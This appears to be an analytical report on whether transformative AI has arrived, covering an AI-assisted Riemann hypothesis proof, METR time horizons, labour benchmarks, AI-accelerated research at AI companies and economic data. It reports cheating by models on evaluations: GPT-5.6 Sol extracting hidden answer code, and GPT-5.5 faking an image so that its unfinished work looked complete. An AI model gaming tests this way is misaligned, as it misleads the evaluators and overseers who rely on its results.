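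Mathematicians can use the result without understanding it. They had proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and those theorems now hold unconditionally. The greater hope was for new methods that would solve other problems. People cannot reuse a method until they understand it, although an AI system might. The proof has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, so it counts for very little so far on an impact criterion.

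### How much of the work was Claude's

Alpöge's four-page note is the main evidence of who did what. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two ideas that already worked together in a simplified case, and that he guided Claude to the right setting for the full problem. This led them to replace Stepanov's technique with a chain of transformations called theta lifts.

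Claude then suggested that the chain for a sum over the numbers up to *X* should have √*X* links, so a sum up to a million would need 1,000. In extracts printed in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says there were tens of contributions of this kind and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His description of them comes from a machine-written summary and, he warns, "might make zero sense".

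Some of the credit belongs to OpenAI, a competitor. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result, related to Stepanov's method, from OpenAI's release and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis. The six weeks therefore exclude OpenAI's work and Alpöge's own years of preparation.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check this account, because Alpöge has not published his prompts or said how much computing he used. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has a reason to praise it, but a mathematician also has a strong reason to claim as much of this proof as he can. He waited until the day after Anthropic's stock market debut to publish. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

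In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. Alpöge's account supports this claim for the final stage, but it doesn't show that Claude could have found the approach alone. If every such discovery needs an expert like Alpöge to choose the direction, the supply of experts will limit how many discoveries AI can make.

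### What forecasters had expected

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had raised the minimum share of zeros known to lie on the line Riemann predicted. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* judged at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

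As recently as July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just days before Alpöge's announcement they expected one in 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected it somewhat sooner than those dates suggest. In October Tao suggested that people and AI might solve the problem together by 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Claude itself put the chance of a proof in the next 40 days at 0.05% when a user asked.

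So almost everyone underestimated either the AI or how soon anyone could solve the problem. Häggström mentions the suggestion that the hypothesis was easier than people had thought. Nate Soares, who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that, if so, much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected.

Some independent evidence suggests that the problem was easier than it looked. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it without AI for almost 12 years. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, told The New York Times that the proof was credible, had no major gaps and took a completely different approach. Masullo says it is not fit for submission. If his proof holds up, one person could solve the problem without AI, and Claude's part in the other proof would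 be better evidence that it works fast than that it can do what no human can.

### Whether the ability carries over to other fields

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that AI's earlier successes might have come from solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but that people had named this one in advance. One of them was Sutherland, who later checked the proof. He said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. Yudkowsky compared the result to a private company producing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is not weapons-grade but comes from a process that could enrich it further.

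A sign that people named in advance is better evidence than one they picked afterwards. But those who named this one were mostly imagining an AI that could prove the hypothesis by itself and would also be formidable at nearly everything else. Alpöge steered Claude, and people now dispute whether the ability extends to everything else. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

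Mathematics suits AI because checking an answer can be quick and reliable. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts and Lean rejects the failures, the chance of at least one valid proof is over 99%. Without a checker, someone who picked an attempt at random would still have a 0.1% chance of picking a valid one. This method doesn't work for an event like a wedding, which can't be held thousands of times to find the best version. In mathematics, developers can also use the checker's results to train the next model.

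Lean settled the dispute over Alpöge's proof in a day, but no program can reliably judge whether a page of prose is good, so people can go on disagreeing about how well models write. In Mowshowitz's weekly review, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that she keeps trying to get models to write prose well and finds it very hard. Hendrycks, who led the work on *A Definition of AGI*, calls Google's newest model great at writing.

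Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI, so his warning does not depend on weddings or prose. Häggström agrees that mathematics has much in common with AI research, and adds that AI has advanced enormously in software engineering and cybersecurity over the past year. Computers can check much of the work in those two fields as well, so this progress is consistent both with his view and with much slower progress elsewhere. AI research is partly checkable, since an experiment can show whether a new training method lowers a model's error. But if each experiment takes a week and costs $1 million, nobody can afford 5,000 of them, and researchers still need to judge which ones are worth running.

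## How much work AI systems can do in practice

By OpenAI's standard, AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work, little of which consists of proofs or puzzle games. The direct way to test Brockman's claim is to give AI systems work that people are paid to do and see how much of it they complete. The result depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on about 71% of the tasks in one test and 2.5% in another.

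### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. The paper found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

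METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task. Models tend to fail more often at tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for eight hours, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

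Time horizons fall sharply as the required success rate rises. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A curve of METR's type through those two points would give about 7 minutes at 90% and less than 2 minutes at 95%. The 90% and 95% figures are rough because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability.

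A 50% success rate may be good enough for a programmer who can easily test the result. It is a much bigger problem when each step relies on the last and nobody checks the work. If a model succeeds at each step of a ten-step job 80% of the time, it finishes the whole job correctly about 11% of the time. At 50% per step, it does so about once in 1,000 attempts.

Trying again helps less than it does in mathematics. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. More attempts would help only with the remaining third, where the results varied.

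### Why the 2026 readings ran out of tasks

METR (2026) expanded its test set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR used estimates for the rest. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same model could complete tasks that take a person 3 hours 6 minutes with 80% success, up from a best figure of 1.5 hours in April.

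Cheating also made time horizons hard to estimate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If METR discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

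The speed of progress is also less certain than the famous chart suggests. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when it switched to the new tasks. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed the results and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 came from moving through this easier range.

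On 20 November, METR published its attempt to catch up, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include some that are much longer and more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

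Even a perfectly accurate measurement by METR would not show that AI can do a day's work in a typical job. METR says its human testers are like new hires or freelancers, who have to work out things that an experienced employee already knows. Its tasks also have clear instructions and, mostly, answers that a program can check. Many jobs involve dealing with other people and doing work that a program can't check.

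### Tests built from paid and office work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests AI models on desk work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals write the tasks based on their own jobs, and other experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. GDPval also has an automated grader, but OpenAI says it does not fully replace the experts.

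The Remote Labor Index, created by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI systems on real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI, it includes 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Together, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human evaluators compare each AI submission with the professional's work, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

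GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on this test, which was also the best score when the test launched. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, less than a year after the launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. Some of the gain may come from better harnesses, including one in which a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it.

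The evaluators capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If every project had reached that limit, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, far more than the median project's $200. The true cost was lower because most projects stayed below the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the one good submission in six.

That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge whose verdicts matched people's on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom. The judge could have detected this only by opening the 3D model, which was crude and unfinished. Automated judges may therefore be most misleading when models become good at producing work that looks finished.

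The index also shows that time horizons are of limited use to employers. Success rates on its projects did not fall as the time people needed rose. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. A 16-hour software horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do any 16-hour job.

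AGI Society lists results that OpenAI has published for Astra on two tests of how well a model uses office software. In OSWorld, the model operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In AutomationBench, it has to carry out workflows across several business applications.

| Test | Result | Who or what grades it | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | GPT-5.2, 70.9% (December 2025) | Experts, in blind comparisons | OpenAI |
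| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5, 15.8% (July 2026) | Human evaluators, against a professional's work | The test's creators |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Astra, 72.6% (September 2026) | Scripts that inspect the computer afterwards, in the original OSWorld | OpenAI |
| AutomationBench | Astra, 41.4% (September 2026) | A program that checks whether the right data ended up in the right place | OpenAI |

None of these results comes close to meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter. A tie counts as a success on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but not under the charter. Astra failed more than half of the tasks on AutomationBench. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld, but operating a computer is only part of a job.

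The Remote Labor Index may make AI look worse than it would in an ordinary office, because many of its projects involve 3D design, video or audio. GDPval has the opposite problem, since each task comes with the instructions and files that an employee might have to track down. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as their scores on these tests improve, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

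Progress may also be too gradual for any one release to mark the arrival of AGI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was improving steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. The study used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from US job descriptions. It included only tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding does not cover physical work.

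A newer model is not always more useful either. In *AI #197*, written in early December, Mowshowitz judged Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent but worse in many practical ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. That is one user's opinion, but GPT-6.2 had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

### From more code to more software

AI agents are most established in everyday use in programming, so it is a good place to see whether doing more tasks leads to more finished products. In July 2026, He and colleagues found that authored pull requests were at 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other people can review before accepting. Counting pull requests shows how much code people submit, but a change can be trivial, and a programmer might split one large change into several.

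In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. On those figures, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the activity for 1.3 times the releases).

The extra activity may still be useful, since each release might contain more features or fewer bugs. But if users badly wanted the extra software, downloads should have risen too. The gap between activity and downloads suggests that writing code wasn't the only limit on output. Someone still has to decide what to build, test that the parts work together and persuade people to use it.

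So a large rise in the work AI does can produce a much smaller rise in what a firm delivers. The same could be true of AI research, where the stakes are higher because faster research could produce better AI, which could speed up research again.

### AI's part in AI research

Most figures on how much AI contributes to AI research come from AI companies. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. It also said it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

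The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave more detail about what the company's agents could do on their own.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
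|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose quickly, but agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a day. The claim to have an intern that can do several days' work therefore depends heavily on people directing it. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

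In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated from these data that AI succeeds 80% of the time at research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. For Google, which published a similar chart, he got about 9 minutes. Extrapolations of METR's trend give much longer horizons: roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times longer) and six hours for Google (41 times longer).

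METR had expected a gap, because an expert who knows a project might finish a task up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR timed. That would still leave a gap of three or four times, which the messiness of real work could explain. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a description of ordinary research. But his figures are less reliable as a measure of progress, because researchers may give their agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which could keep the success rate flat even as the agents improve.

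OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful despite the failures. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The company also asked them two hypothetical questions about what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power to one question and 40% of its staff to the other.

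Agents do much worse when they have to choose what is worth doing. In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may be hard to satisfy when they have already answered the question their own way. Similarly, Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November tests, METR's staff found none of them useful.

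### Whether AI is speeding up AI progress

The strongest outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

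The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Naam thinks much of the acceleration visible in public data was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would fit the lower figure for the industry as a whole.

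METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic was working at twice its old pace with AI's help and would have been working at 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings are compatible if the money went on staff, data or experiments.

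The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher figure from staff. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the company's work as a whole could still be only twice as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes about half as long.

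The finding is newer than Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", but the two are closer than they look. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

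Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR also admits that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Models still do badly on other kinds of task, such as designing a useful evaluation.

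### Recursive self-improvement as a sign of arrival

Some people would say that AGI has arrived when AI can improve itself without help. Whether this has happened depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI defines it as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, which has already begun, at least at Anthropic. The Indian Express defines it as an AI designing and building its own successor with no human intervention. No published evidence shows a system doing that, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them.

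Doubling the pace of AI progress once does not necessarily lead to a second doubling. Suppose Anthropic now makes in six months the progress that used to take it a year, and the resulting model makes research twice as fast again. If the next advance of that size is no harder, it takes three months, and the one after that could take six weeks. But if each advance needs twice as much research as the one before, each still takes six months. Shortages of computing power for experiments could slow progress further.

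In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, having changed its mind several times as it learned more. It also considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

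In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz calls the situation grim and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. So even one of the commentators most alarmed by METR's report treats full automation as still to come.

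An AI system that designed its own successors would not meet every definition of transformative AI. It would still depend on people to build its chips and power stations, so it would not be the self-sufficient AI population that Cotra describes. If it was good only at AI research, which is a very small share of the world's work, it would not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI either. It would still matter, because its successors might learn to do the rest of that work much sooner than people now expect, which would leave governments less time to respond.

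## What growth, jobs and market prices show

By an impact criterion, transformative AI has arrived only if it has already changed the world, so the evidence has to come from economic data instead of tests. World output is growing at about 3% a year, a tenth of the rate that would count as transformative growth. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% in three months. This was its fastest growth in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026), but one strong quarter is not enough to establish a trend. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows that growth also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025 but was only 0.2% in the last quarter of that year.

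### Spending on AI and gains from using it

AI can add to growth in two ways. Companies can build data centres and buy chips, which adds to gross domestic product (GDP) as investment even if nobody uses them. People can also use AI to produce more with the labour and equipment they already have. Only these productivity gains can keep making a country richer after companies stop building.

Investment clearly plays a large part at the moment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first official estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3%, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres, so some of the AI boom displaces other investment. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual pace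 of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (Hindustan Times, 2026). That is about 0.3% of US output, excluding the computers inside the data centres.

Many of those computers are imported, and imports do not count towards GDP. If a company spends $1 million on imported chips, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so GDP stays the same. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) concludes that AI investment is holding growth back, citing an analysts' estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter. But the equipment also adds to investment, so its direct effect on GDP is close to zero.

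AI may also be raising growth through the stock market. Consumer spending grew at a 4.2% rate, and The Standard attributes most of this to richer households, whose shares had gained value before a recent sell-off in AI stocks. Someone who buys a car because their Nvidia shares have gone up adds to GDP even if AI has not made anyone more productive.

Productivity figures are a better guide to the gains from use. US output per hour worked rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity growth has improved, but it was no faster in the past year than the average since 2019. Language models can't explain all of the improvement,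 since the period starts three years before ChatGPT. Even if AI had caused all of it, an extra 0.7 points a year would put AI in the same class as electricity or computers.

The Bureau published its estimate before the government revised third-quarter growth up from 3.4% to 4.3%. The next estimate may therefore be two or three tenths of a point higher, which would not change the conclusion.

Output per hour can also rise just because workers have more equipment. Economists therefore prefer total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a firm doubles its spending on computers and its staff produce 5% more an hour, total factor productivity may not rise at all. During an investment boom, output per hour is likely to overstate the gains from the technology.

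### Employment

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). They had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Factories and building firms both cut jobs in 2025 but have together added almost 200,000 in 2026, partly because of data centres.

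The fall in unemployment is less reassuring because the labour force also shrank, by about 1.04 million over the year, according to International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million, so the household survey behind both figures implies that roughly as many people were working as a year before. Economists suggest that retirement and tighter immigration shrank the labour force.

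Layoffs are historically low, and they would probably be high if AI were quickly taking over most jobs. But low unemployment doesn't rule out a transformation, because people who lose one kind of work may find another. The industrial revolution moved millions of people from farms to factories without leaving most of them permanently unemployed.

Workers' share of US output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune. This is consistent with machines replacing labour, but the share had been falling for years before language models existed, so AI can't be the only cause.

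### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of US workers, to compare jobs that AI could affect a lot, such as programming and customer service, with jobs that it could affect much less. An August 2026 update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% in the first version. The update found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

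Their explanation is that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, so employers need fewer beginners. Critics have pointed out other possible causes from the same period. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in 2022, and a US tax change that year made it more expensive to employ software developers. Some firms may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, not because it could already do it.

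The researchers partly addressed this by comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so a firm that was doing badly overall would not produce the gap. The result also held when they left out technology firms. This makes the pandemic explanation less likely but still possible, because firms that want to save money usually stop hiring before they dismiss experienced staff, so beginners would suffer first whatever the reason for the cuts.

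A gap like this would barely affect the national figures. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall would be about 0.4% of all jobs. The Stanford finding and a 4% unemployment rate can therefore both be right. The finding could be an early sign of something much larger or a problem confined to a few occupations.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, a figure the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. The survey gives a bakery with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000, so if large firms adopt AI sooner, more than 22% of workers are at firms that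 use it. A firm also counts as a user if it only uses AI to write an occasional advertisement.

Large companies are using AI more but have trouble turning it into profit. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of surveyed firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

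The flat 37% is stronger evidence that AI has not raised most firms' profits than that it has not raised their productivity, because firms can become more productive without earning more. If every accountancy firm halves its costs, competition may force them all to cut their fees, in which case customers would gain and profits would stay the same.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to predict the gains from AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He used Hulten's theorem, which implies that if part of an economy becomes cheaper to run, total factor productivity rises by roughly that part's share of output multiplied by the cost saving.

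He calculated the share from earlier research, which suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by pay, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%. He based the saving on experiments in which people used early AI tools for writing and customer service, and estimated that AI cut labour costs by 27%. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total cost saving was 14.4%. The gain over the whole ten years was therefore 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66%.

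Those inputs are now out of date. The experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision, a different technology. Anyone who thinks today's agents can do far more can use higher numbers. The first row of this table is Acemoglu's estimate, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Share of output affected | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year |
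|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.2% |

The scenario in the third row would add more to US growth each year than all productivity growth does now, but the economy would still grow at perhaps 5%. Even in the last row, where every task costs nothing, growth falls well short of 30%.

That last result is absurd, because output would more than double if everything were free. Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works only for small changes. A formula for larger ones assumes that people keep spending the same share of their money on each kind of task. If *s* is the share of output affected and *c* is the cost saving, AI multiplies output by (1/(1 − *c*))ˢ. Raising growth from 3% to 30% for ten years would make the economy about ten times larger than it would otherwise have been. By this formula,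 that requires a 90% saving on every task in the economy, or a 99% saving on half of them.

Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that cheap tasks can partly substitute for expensive ones. If they can't, an economy in which AI did half of all work at no cost could at most double its output, since the other half would take as long as before.

On the other hand, Acemoglu's method also leaves out the value of a new drug or a new source of energy, because it measures only savings on tasks that people already do. People who expect transformative growth mostly expect it from faster research, so they can accept his arithmetic for office work and still think it misses the most important effect. Their case depends on whether AI's success in mathematics and programming carries over to other fields, which economic data cannot yet show.

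### Delay or slow diffusion

The modest effects in economic data could mean that AI is less useful than its test scores suggest. Alternatively, AI may be very useful, and either the gains are on their way but don't show up in current statistics, or they will arrive gradually over decades.

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out the first explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new technology, firms have to train staff, reorganise work and develop new products. This takes labour and money, but statisticians don't count most of the results as output, because nobody sells them. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so the firm seems 10% less productive, although the ten are building something valuable. When the redesign is finished and all 100 employees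 produce 120 units, productivity seems to leap. A graph of measured productivity over time therefore dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

Electrification is the usual example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories at the end of the century, as the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. Early adopters often replaced a single large steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange machines in the order of the work.

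McKinsey's figures fit this account, since firms are using more agents but no more firms are seeing any profit. But almost any disappointing result could be blamed on a delay, so the explanation needs a time limit. If it is right, the firms that reorganised first should pull ahead of their competitors within a few years, even while the national average hardly moves. If they don't, a lack of benefits will seem a more likely explanation.

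Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the other explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting people to adopt those products. Methods can improve in months, but the later steps depend on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis, for example, needs evidence from its own patients, agreement on who is liable and staff who know when to overrule the system.

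Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still be important. If they are right, AI could reach Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle grade of transformation, as electricity did, without ever reaching Karnofsky's standard. They differ from the J-curve's supporters mainly over speed, since the changes they have in mind take decades, while a firm can finish a redesign in a few years.

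Their account is weakest where AI can bypass existing institutions. A new company can build all its work around AI and take customers from an older rival that is still deciding how to use it. AI agents might also do some of the work of redesigning how companies operate. Neither would help much in medicine or construction, where a new company faces the same regulators as an old one, but software and online services could change faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

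### The interest-rate test

Unlike national statistics, which describe the past, bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using these prices to find out whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, borrowers compete for fewer savings, so real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates rise.

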